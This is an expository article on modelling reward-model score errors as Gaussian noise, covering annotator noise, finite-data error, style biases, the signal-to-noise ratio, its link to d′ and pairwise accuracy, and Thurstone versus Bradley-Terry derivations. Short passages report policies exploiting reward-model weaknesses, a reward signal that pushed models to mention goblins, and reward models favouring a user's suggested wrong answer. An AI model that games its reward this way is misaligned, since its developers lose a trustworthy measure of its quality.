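# Gaussian signal-plus-noise models of reward models and the signal-to-noise ratio

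## Reward models, preference labels and three kinds of noise

A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each response to a prompt a numerical score meant to track the response's quality. AI developers rely on these scores for tasks where no program can check the answer. The scores contain errors. Theorists often use an idealised version in which each score is the response's true quality, rescaled, plus an error drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and they summarise the reward model by a signal-to-noise ratio.

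*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these errors with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". It compares the scores that two leading reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, give to eight candidate answers. Six are correct: Simona Halep and Novak Djokovic won singles titles, and Hsieh Su-wei, Barbora Strýcová, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won doubles titles. Nothing in the question favours one of them over another, but their scores differ widely. Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below one of the two wrong answers.

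The *true utility* of a response is the quality that its score is meant to track. The six champions have equal true utility, so it cannot explain the gaps between their scores. The *score error* is the part of a score that true utility does not explain.

### From preference labels to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Most reward models are therefore trained on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator, human or machine, judged to be better. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and includes the explanation that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than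 long ones. The other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into the training set.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text, replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The network scores both responses in each labelled pair, and training adjusts its weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of such comparisons, a larger score gap means a higher probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. This probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a single score such as Djokovic's −1.3 has meaning only relative to other scores.

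This procedure has no direct way to record that two answers are equally good. Some labelling interfaces offer a tie, but others force a choice, and according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces the judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An annotator who had to choose between Djokovic and Farah would produce a label that looks just like the one about the sky. The labels would show that the answers are equal only if many annotators compared the two and split evenly.

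Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. The simpler is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model.

*Reinforcement learning* from a learned reward changes the language model itself, which is called the *policy* in this setting. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective also penalizes moving far from the original model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. When the reward model is trained on human labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

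Scoring errors among equally good answers do more harm in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. If best-of-N selection returns Djokovic instead of Farah, the user loses nothing; selection does harm only when a wrong answer outscores the right ones. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, however, act on the difference between a response's score and the average score of a batch of responses. When every response in the batch names a real champion, there is nothing to learn, but Djokovic still scores above the average and Farah below it, so the algorithm shifts the policy toward Djokovic and away from Farah.

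### Noise in the labels

Writers on reward models use "noise" for at least three things, one of which is the unreliability of annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated an identical exchange (a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs differed by that much, but the paired prompts were only similar, and in some pairs one was more harmful than the other. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording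 of the same request.

Disagreement between people is different because neither side has to be mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values. In such cases, no single true utility exists until somebody decides whose judgement counts, and that decision determines what counts as an error. Even the Wimbledon case involves a small decision of this kind, because a follower of singles tennis might genuinely prefer to hear about Djokovic. Viswanathan and colleagues hold that average preferences over the six champions should usually be equal, and that any tilt is an artefact of how people rate. That seems right for trivia, but a similar claim about poems would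 be much harder to defend.

Mistaken labels also don't always produce mistaken scores. If annotators err independently and in no common direction, their mistakes average out over many labels. Training also makes use of their disagreement, giving a response a modest lead in score if it wins 75% of comparisons and a large lead if it wins 99%. Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Still, this evidence makes it unwise to assume that label noise is symmetric.

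It is unclear how much of this noise ordinary preference data contains. PRISM and PluriHarms supplied ratings of single items on a 100-point scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of noise in public preference datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%. At 50%, a label is no more informative than a coin toss. The paper also describes the noise as uneven, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

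### Error from a finite training set

Even perfect labels would leave a second source of error. A typical training set has hundreds of thousands of pairs, which cover very little of what people can write, and training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty epistemic. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for measuring it, treats it separately from label noise. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty about the score but doesn't make annotators more consistent.

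Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, showed this error by training ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten scores for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. On each of four benchmark sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a good response was above 3.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. That spread is large, because if the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 between two responses means an 88% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scored one. The gap between the better and the worse response also varied across the models, so they did not differ merely by a constant, which would have been harmless.

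The ten reward models share one network, which Banerjee and colleagues trained first and then froze. They then trained ten small output layers on top of it, all on the same data. Training each layer is the same fitting problem, which generally has one best solution, so the layers' scores probably differ because training had not yet erased the effect of their random starting weights. The experiment shows that an identical recipe can give different scores, but it does not measure how much the scores would change with a fresh set of labels or with ten networks trained separately from the start.

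Changing the random seed seems to affect a reward model most on prompts with several equally good answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports results for a reward model retrained with five random seeds and tested on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, while the score on the "Ties" subset, which contains prompts with several acceptable answers, varied by 0.072.

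### Scores that follow style

The third kind of noise is systematic rather than random, because reward models respond consistently to features unrelated to quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in ranking those answers above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. They also took questions on which a model ranked the right answer first and had the user suggest a wrong one. The models then ranked the wrong answer first between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

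The direction of a bias can differ between reward models. The oldest of the five favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that tendency, penalised length so much that short wrong answers scored higher than long correct ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists smaller features that can also change a score, including the number of paragraphs and the exclamation mark in "Sure!".

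According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), such biases arise because the irrelevant features each carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another. Careful answers are often longer than careless ones, so a model trained to predict annotators' choices will learn to use length. More labels of the same kind would only strengthen the bias, and ten retrained networks could all share it. These two properties distinguish a bias from the error caused by a finite training set, although nobody can tell the two apart from one score of a single trained network.

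### How a fixed error can be random

A trained reward model in normal use is deterministic, so it gives the answer "Robert Farah" the same score every time. In *ABC-Align* (2026), each simulated human label includes a fresh Gaussian draw, while the biased machine "teacher" has the wrong weights but no random draw, so its mistakes repeat exactly.

The randomness in the Gaussian model comes from the responses. As Viswanathan and colleagues state, the error is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, but the response is drawn at random from a language model. If we sample many responses to one prompt and keep only those of equal true utility, their scores will scatter, and the histogram of that scatter is the distribution of the score error. In the same sense, each adult has a fixed height, but the height of the next adult to walk through a door is random.

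Scoring the same response again does not reduce the error, because the error is the same each time. The distribution of the error depends on both the reward model and the language model. With the same reward model, errors on the Wimbledon prompt will vary little for a language model that almost always answers "Djokovic" and a great deal for one whose answers range over all six champions. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the error distribution changes during training.

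Most importantly, a policy can learn a fixed error, but it can't learn random errors. If some feature of a response reliably raises its score, training will produce more of that feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature-words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

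Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the score equals the true reward plus a Gaussian error, but their error varies across possible reward models scoring the same response, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues' error varies across responses scored by the same reward model. These two spreads can differ considerably. If all ten of Banerjee's models shared a bias towards confident phrasing, the bias would not increase the disagreement among them, but it would increase the spread of scores across equally good responses. Disagreement among retrained models is therefore a poor substitute for the error spread of the one model that a developer uses.

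### Why a simple model is wanted

A complete account of a reward model's errors would need an entry for every possible response, but the Gaussian model summarizes them with one number, the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the rise in average score when a response becomes one step better, divided by the spread of scores among equally good responses. If developers also know how quality varies among the responses, they can use the ratio to estimate how often the better of two responses will get the higher score, how much they gain by choosing the best of 64 responses instead of the best of 4, and how much of a policy's rising score reflects better answers.

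The best reward models agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on the first RewardBench and 84% on the second. But most of those tests assume that one response is better than the others, so benchmark accuracy provides little information about how a model scores six correct answers to one question. The signal-to-noise ratio applies to both situations but requires strong assumptions. One is that scores scatter equally at every level of quality. Viswanathan and colleagues adopt this assumption to simplify their calculations and write that it likely would not hold in practice.

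## The Gaussian model and what its signal-to-noise ratio measures

The Gaussian model describes the scores that one reward model gives to different responses to a single prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues write each score as

r = s·u + d + η

In the simplest version, the true utility u is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The offset d is then the average score of the bad responses, and the signal gap s is how far the average good response scores above it. The score error η has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation σ, the error spread, is the same for good and bad responses. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap measured in error spreads:

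ρ = s/σ

Suppose bad answers to some prompt average −20, good answers average −10, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 5. Then s is 10, σ is 5 and ρ is 2. About two-thirds of the bad answers score between −25 and −15, and about two-thirds of the good ones score between −15 and −5. The groups overlap, so some bad answers outscore some good ones. The same reward model could have a different gap, spread and ρ on another prompt.

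### What the equation assumes

With only two levels of utility, some of the equation's assumptions hold automatically. Linearity requires every step up in utility to raise the average score by the same amount, and here there is only one step. The error can always be given a mean of zero, because s and d can be set to match the two groups' average scores. The assumptions that could be false are that utility has just two levels, that the scores at each level are normally distributed, and that their spread is the same at both levels.

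Two levels of utility suit the Wimbledon prompt, where an answer is right or wrong, but suit an essay poorly. Viswanathan and colleagues define utility to allow any finite number of levels, on the grounds that people can perceive only a limited number of differences in quality. Their proofs for Gaussian errors cover two levels, and they expect the results to hold for more. With more than two levels, linearity becomes a real restriction, because an improvement from poor to fair must raise the average score as much as one from fair to excellent.

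*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a deeper problem for any version with more than two levels. It argues that if people only compare responses in pairs, it is unclear whether true reward has meaningful numerical values beyond the ordering. If it doesn't, there is no basis for treating the step from poor to fair as equal to the step from fair to excellent. A theorist could define the utility scale so that average scores rise linearly along it, but that linearity would be a convention, not a fact about the reward model. This objection doesn't apply to the two-level version, because the only information in two levels is their order.

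The calculations below also assume that the errors of two responses are independent. This holds if a language model generates the responses separately. Each error is a fixed function of its own response, so once we know which responses are good, one error does not help predict the other. Independence can fail when somebody chooses the pair. If a benchmark's designers match each correct answer with a wrong one in the same style, both answers get whatever bonus the reward model gives that style, and the bonus cancels when the designers compare the scores.

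### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Reward models use very different scales. On the Wimbledon prompt, Skywork V1 scored Djokovic 18 points above Farah, and ArmoRM scored him 0.052 points above. Neither gap is informative unless we know how far apart that reward model's scores for right and wrong answers usually are.

The ratio ρ removes this difficulty. If we multiply every score by a positive number a and add a constant b, the signal gap becomes a·s and the error spread becomes a·σ, so their ratio stays the same, and b changes only the offset. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, prove a stronger result for the same two-group model, which they apply to police stops of pedestrians who either carry weapons or don't. If two such models have the same ρ and the same share of weapon-carriers, then the probabilities that an observer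 would infer from the signals have the same distribution. For a reward model, this means that ρ and the share of good responses determine how much the scores reveal about quality, whatever units the scores are in.

Nonlinear transformations of the scores do change ρ. For example, a developer might map all scores to the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. Every response would keep its rank, so pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choices would not change. But the gap and the spread would shrink by different proportions, and the scores in each group would no longer be normal. The formulas therefore apply on a scale that makes both groups normal with equal spread, if such a scale exists. Their predictions about rankings then hold on any other scale that preserves the order.

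### Comparing two responses

Take one good response, a, and one bad response, b. Their scores differ by

r(a) − r(b) = s + η(a) − η(b)

The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with variance 2σ² and hence standard deviation σ√2. The good response gets the higher score unless this difference falls below −s, which is s/(σ√2), or ρ/√2, standard deviations below its mean. This gives the formula that Viswanathan and colleagues prove:

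pairwise accuracy = Φ(ρ/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Share of bad responses that outscore the average good one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 1 | 76% | 16% |
| 2 | 92% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.003% |

As ρ increases, accuracy rises quickly and then flattens, so when accuracy is high, small differences in it correspond to large differences in ρ. Raising ρ from 2 to 3 adds only six percentage points of accuracy, but it cuts the share of bad responses that outscore the average good one by a factor of about 17.

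If utility has several levels, the pairwise accuracy for responses k levels apart is Φ(kρ/√2). A reward model with a ratio of 1 correctly ranks responses one level apart 76% of the time and responses two levels apart 92% of the time. These figures include correct rankings with any difference in score, however small, so requiring a minimum difference would lower them.

The formula also depends on the shape of the error distribution. In their main analysis, Viswanathan and colleagues use errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so the two groups never overlap and the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. These errors have a standard deviation of s/√12, which makes the ratio of the gap s to the standard deviation about 3.46. Gaussian errors with the same ratio would put about 0.7% of unequal pairs in the wrong order.

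A published measurement allows a rough check. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model score AI agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks. They divided the average score gap between correct and incorrect attempts by the gap's standard deviation and called the result a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio equals ρ/√2 in the Gaussian model, so applying Φ to it should give the pairwise accuracy.

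Each score was an average over possible score tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the language model gave them. Kwok and colleagues made the scores finer by increasing the number of tokens from 1 to 20, and their ratio rose from 0.775 to 0.799, which corresponds to ρ rising from 1.10 to 1.13. The formula predicts an accuracy of 78.1% with 1 token, five points above the reported 73.1%, and 78.8% with 20 tokens, which is close to the reported 77.5%.

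The formula also accounts for only 0.7 points of a 4.4-point improvement. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since coarse scores often give both attempts the same number and a tie does not count as a win. The pairs also came from many tasks, so their score gaps need not follow a single Gaussian distribution. Kwok and colleagues describe accuracy as a monotonic function of their ratio, but this is guaranteed only if the distribution of gaps keeps the same shape. The conversion to ρ is even less secure, because the language model read both attempts in one prompt, so its errors on the two were probably not independent.

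### What one score reveals

A user who has only one response may want to know how likely it is to be good. To work this out, measure its score in error spreads above the average bad response:

z = (r − d)/σ

For bad responses, z has a normal distribution centred on 0, and for good responses one centred on ρ. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The evidence that a response is good is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at z. The density for bad responses is proportional to exp(−z²/2) and the density for good ones to exp(−(z − ρ)²/2), so the evidence is

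z²/2 − (z − ρ)²/2 = ρz − ρ²/2

The squared terms in z cancel and leave a straight line, so each extra error spread adds ρ to the log-odds. The final log-odds that the response is good equal this evidence plus the log-odds before seeing the score, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of good responses. Pierson and colleagues use the same formula to turn a signal into the probability that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon.

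In the earlier example, bad answers to the prompt average −20, good ones average −10 and the spread is 5. A score of −15 has a z of 1 and provides no evidence either way, because it lies halfway between the two averages. A score of −10 has a z of 2 and adds 2 to the log-odds that the answer is good, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A score of −5 multiplies them by about 55.

If only one answer in ten is good, the odds that an answer is good start at 1 to 9. An answer that scores −5 then has an 86% chance of being good, but one that scores −10, the average for good answers, has only a 45% chance. Bad answers are so much more common that the few that score around −10 outnumber the good answers that do.

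The straight line follows from the Gaussian assumption. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the log-odds for any error distribution that does not depend on utility. A bad response needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score, so the strength of the evidence that a response is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is. With Gaussian errors, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one as the score rises, so the evidence grows without limit and a response with a high enough score is almost certainly good. With other error distributions, the evidence can level off or decline. Pierson and colleagues show that the two groups must also have the same spread for the probability to rise steadily with the signal.

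### The sensitivity index d′

Psychologists have long used the same ratio to measure how well people detect faint signals. In signal detection theory, an observer receives evidence and reports a signal if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the theory to airport screeners. Images of bags that contain a prohibited item produce more evidence on average than images of bags that don't, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the means of the two distributions, divided by their common standard deviation. ρ is the same quantity as d′ if we treat good responses as the signal and bad ones as the noise.

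This connection provides a second way to calculate ρ. Suppose that a developer accepts every response whose z exceeds a threshold t. The hit rate H, which is the share of good responses accepted, is Φ(ρ − t). The false-alarm rate F, the share of bad responses accepted, is Φ(−t). Applying the inverse of Φ to both and subtracting gives

Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) = (ρ − t) − (−t) = ρ

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses this formula to study when language models choose to act.

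ρ does not depend on the threshold, so it measures the quality of the scores separately from the strictness of the person using them. With a ratio of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages, a developer accepts 84% of good responses and 16% of bad ones. A second developer who sets the threshold half an error spread higher accepts 69% of good responses and 6.7% of bad ones. Both pairs of percentages give a ratio of 2, though the hit rates alone might suggest that the second developer has a worse reward model.

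A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good response outscores a randomly chosen bad one, which is the pairwise accuracy for that prompt. Solving the accuracy formula for ρ gives ρ = √2·Φ⁻¹(pairwise accuracy). *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the same conversion for the area under the curve.

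The comparison with human observers is limited because a reward model gives a response the same score every time, while a tired screener may see the same image differently on a second viewing. *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a 2026 paper that applies signal detection theory to language models' confidence in their answers, calls its use of the theory "functional, not literal". The same description fits reward models, since the formulas require only two overlapping distributions of scores.

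### Graded utility and the proxy correlation

When utility varies continuously, there is no natural "one step", so ρ depends on the unit. Switching from a 10-point quality scale to a 100-point one would divide the signal gap by ten and leave the error spread alone. One solution is to use the standard deviation of utility among the responses to the prompt as the unit. If the error is independent of utility, the variance of the scores is then s² + σ², and the covariance between score and utility is s. The proxy correlation, c, is therefore

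c = s/√(s² + σ²) = ρ/√(1 + ρ²)

In the binary version, a step runs from bad to good. When the two classes are equally common, utility has a standard deviation of one half, so half of the signal gap takes the place of s in the formula:

c = ρ/√(4 + ρ²), or equivalently ρ = 2c/√(1 − c²)

Ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to correlations of about 0.24, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83.

The correlation depends on both the reward model and how common good responses are. If a share p of the responses is good, the standard deviation of utility is √(p(1 − p)) instead of one half. With a ratio of 2, the correlation is 0.71 when half of the responses are good, 0.51 when a tenth are, and 0.20 when one in a hundred is. Pairwise accuracy is 92% in all three cases. A researcher who tested a reward model on a harder prompt, where fewer responses are good, could see the correlation fall even though the reward model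 separated good responses from bad ones equally well.

The same correlation can also correspond to different accuracies. With two equally common classes, a correlation of c = 0.71 means that the reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs with unequal utility. If utility is instead normally distributed, the accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, which is only 75%. Accuracy is lower because many pairs then differ very little in utility, and the reward model ranks those pairs little better than chance. Converting a correlation into an accuracy therefore requires knowing how utility varies among the responses.

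The log-odds formula has a continuous counterpart. Gui and colleagues, who choose units in which s is 1, show that expected utility rises with the score at a rate of Var(u | r)/σ², where Var(u | r) is the variance in utility among responses with score r. An extra point therefore raises expected utility most at scores where this variance is largest.

Notation and definitions differ between papers. In *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on unreliable feedback, ρ is a noise ratio, the rate at which feedback is wrong, so a high value is bad. Gui and colleagues use ρ with a subscript for a correlation. Kwok and colleagues report a ratio that is smaller than the one defined here by a factor of √2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also divides a score gap by a combined spread, but it gives each response its own spread, which represents uncertainty in human preferences.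 In signal detection theory, c is the criterion, not a correlation.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually report one accuracy for a whole set of prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy separately for each prompt and then takes the mean. Putting that mean into the formula for ρ does not give the mean ρ, because accuracy is not a linear function of ρ.

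Suppose that half of the prompts have a ratio of 1 and the other half a ratio of 3. The average ratio is 2, which would give 92% accuracy if every prompt had it. The actual accuracies are 76% and 98%, which average 87%, the same accuracy as if every prompt had a ratio of only 1.6. Easy prompts cannot make up for hard ones, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Raising the ratio on the easy prompts from 3 to 10 would raise the average ratio from 2 to 5.5 but add less than one point to the mean accuracy.

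If every ratio is positive, the conversion underestimates the true average unless all prompts have the same ratio. On prompts where the reward model tends to score bad responses above good ones, s and ρ are negative, and the error can go in either direction.

Perception researchers sometimes average in the opposite order. *Visual encoding of partial unknown shape boundaries* averages d′ across participants and then converts the result into a proportion of correct judgements. For the prompts above, this procedure would give 92%, the accuracy at the average d′, instead of 87%, the average accuracy.

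Pooling the raw scores causes a different error. Two prompts might each have a signal gap of 10 and an error spread of 5, and so a ratio of 2, but have bad responses that average −20 on one prompt and 0 on the other. If an analyst puts the scores of all the good responses in one histogram and those of all the bad ones in another, the difference between the prompts widens the spread in each histogram to about 11, and the ratio appears to be about 0.9. Subtracting each prompt's average bad score before pooling restores the correct value.

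## Why reward errors are assumed to be Gaussian

The accuracy table and the straight-line rule for log-odds both require Gaussian errors. Viswanathan and colleagues offer some support for this assumption by writing that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry model often give approximately Gaussian rewards, citing *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024). That paper considers Gaussian noise in annotators' judgements and Gaussian true utilities, but it does not show that the scores of trained reward models are Gaussian.

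In a worked example, Sun and colleagues assume that a language model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed true utilities and that annotators make more mistakes on pairs with closer utilities. From these assumptions, they calculate that annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on how discerning the annotators are and how much the responses vary.

Viswanathan and colleagues also cite the paper to support a different Gaussian from the one in their theory. The Gaussian in their theory describes errors across responses. In their practical method, they score the same response several times with random parts of the network switched off, and they assume those scores are normally distributed. Without the citation, the Gaussian assumption rests on more general arguments.

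### Noise in annotators' judgements

The oldest argument comes from psychology. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare things by noisy impressions of them. Suppose that responses a and b have true utilities that differ by Δ, and that an annotator's impression of each response is its true utility plus some noise, e_a or e_b. The annotator prefers a whenever e_b − e_a is less than Δ. In the Thurstone model, the two noises are independent normal variables with standard deviation τ, so their difference is normal with standard deviation τ√2, and

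P(a preferred) = Φ(Δ/(τ√2))

This is the pairwise accuracy formula from the previous section, with the annotator's noise in place of the reward model's error.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same reasoning if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. A standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If e_a happens to equal x, the annotator prefers a when e_b falls below x + Δ. To get the overall probability, we average over x, weighting each value by its density, e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)). Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the average into a simple integral:

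P(a preferred) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−Δ))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

The result is the logistic function. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that the difference between the two noises has a logistic distribution, and they address a concern that this assumption is inconsistent for three responses. The noise difference between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Giving each response its own Gumbel noise removes the problem, because both differences in the sum then include the second response's noise and are not independent.

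After rescaling, the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so most comparisons cannot be used to tell which is right. Their predictions differ more in relative terms when one response is much better than the other. At a gap of 5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the worse response 0.67% of the time, and the matching Thurstone model predicts 0.17%. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the logistic curve, to mathematical convenience and a better fit to data. Reward models are usually trained with this model, so their training does not assume Gaussian noise even in the labels.

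Inconsistent choices can also have causes other than random noise. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) lists two: people may be unable to tell close options apart, and they may have several conflicting utilities. For example, an annotator who values both brevity and completeness has no single utility to which noise could be added.

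### Why label noise is not score error

Even if annotators' noise were exactly Gaussian, the errors in the fitted scores need not be. Suppose that two responses differ by 1 in true utility and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer the better one 73% of the time. A developer who collects n labels on this pair can estimate the gap as the logarithm of wins divided by losses. The standard error of this estimate is about

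1/√(n·p(1 − p))

where p is the 73%. With 100 labels the standard error is 0.23, and with 10,000 labels it is 0.023. The annotators are as noisy as before, but the error in the estimated gap has almost disappeared.

The fit needs some noise in the labels. If annotators always chose the better response, the labels would show which response was better but not by how much, and the fit would push the scores apart without limit.

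Experiments with artificial noise show the same averaging. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model reached 75.7% average accuracy on RewardBench when half of its training labels were random, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Accuracy fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared training on 300,000 noiseless labels with training on labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend kept its form with the noisy labels but fitted slightly less tightly, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed to average out the noise.

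When labels are limited, some of the annotators' noise reaches the reward model's scores. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels and used them to choose the best of 500 responses. The choices got worse as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. But this result gives no reason to expect Gaussian errors. A label records only which response the annotator preferred, so the distribution of the annotator's noise is mostly lost before training begins. The distribution of the score errors depends on how the network learns from the labels.

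### Annotators and prompts with different noise

Both derivations assume that every judgement has noise of the same size and shape, but some datasets appear to be far noisier than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Some of these labels may be contested rather than wrong, so the percentages are a rough guide. The noise is also uneven within each dataset.

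When labeling mistakes are more common on some prompts than others, they shrink the fitted score gaps by different amounts. Suppose that a good and a bad response differ by 2, so that careful annotators prefer the good one 88% of the time. If mistakes reverse 20% of the labels on this prompt, the good response wins only 73% of comparisons, and the fitted gap settles at about 1.0. If mistakes reverse 40% of the labels on another prompt with the same true gap, the good response wins 58%, and the fitted gap settles at about 0.3. More labels with the same error rates would not correct this, and a Gaussian error with a mean of zero does not describe it.

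Annotators' mistakes can also depend on the response. If annotators skim long answers and misjudge them more often than short ones, the errors in the fitted scores will depend on length. The separate spreads in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* allow for some of this variation, but estimating both a mean and a spread from the same comparisons is a problem.

Differences between annotators cause a separate distortion, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyse in *The Sign Estimator*. In one version of their example, 70% of annotators prefer a response to an alternative by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by 10 units. On average, the response is worse by 2.3 units. But the majority chooses it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so it wins 51% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it slightly higher than the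 alternative. Making the minority's dislike stronger would change almost nothing, because they already reject the response almost every time.

Aouad and colleagues prove a general version for utilities that are linear in a response's features, when the differences in features between paired responses are normally distributed. Up to scale, the fitted utility is then an average of the annotators' utilities, weighted by the variance of each annotator's choices, so undecided annotators count for more than confident ones. In simulations with digital twins of real users, standard training ranked responses differently from the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons. An alternative that depends only on whether the scores put each pair in the labelled order reduced this to 8%. These differences are errors only if average utility is the right target, but collecting more labels from the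 same people won't remove them in either case.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled labels. Suppose that three annotators rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle with these proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The Bradley-Terry model would require each response to outscore the next by log 2, or about 0.69, which is impossible because the differences around the cycle must add up to zero. No single utility could have produced these preferences, so the misfit is not an error around a true value. Dong and colleagues also show that a network that distinguishes more responses can be harder to fit in this respect, because it exposes more cycles.

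### Estimation error in large samples

A second argument is statistical. Developers fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If a model has a fixed number of parameters and the number of independent observations, n, is large, the errors of maximum-likelihood estimates are approximately normal under standard conditions and shrink in proportion to 1/√n. For example, the estimated score gap between two responses with thousands of labels has an approximately normal error.

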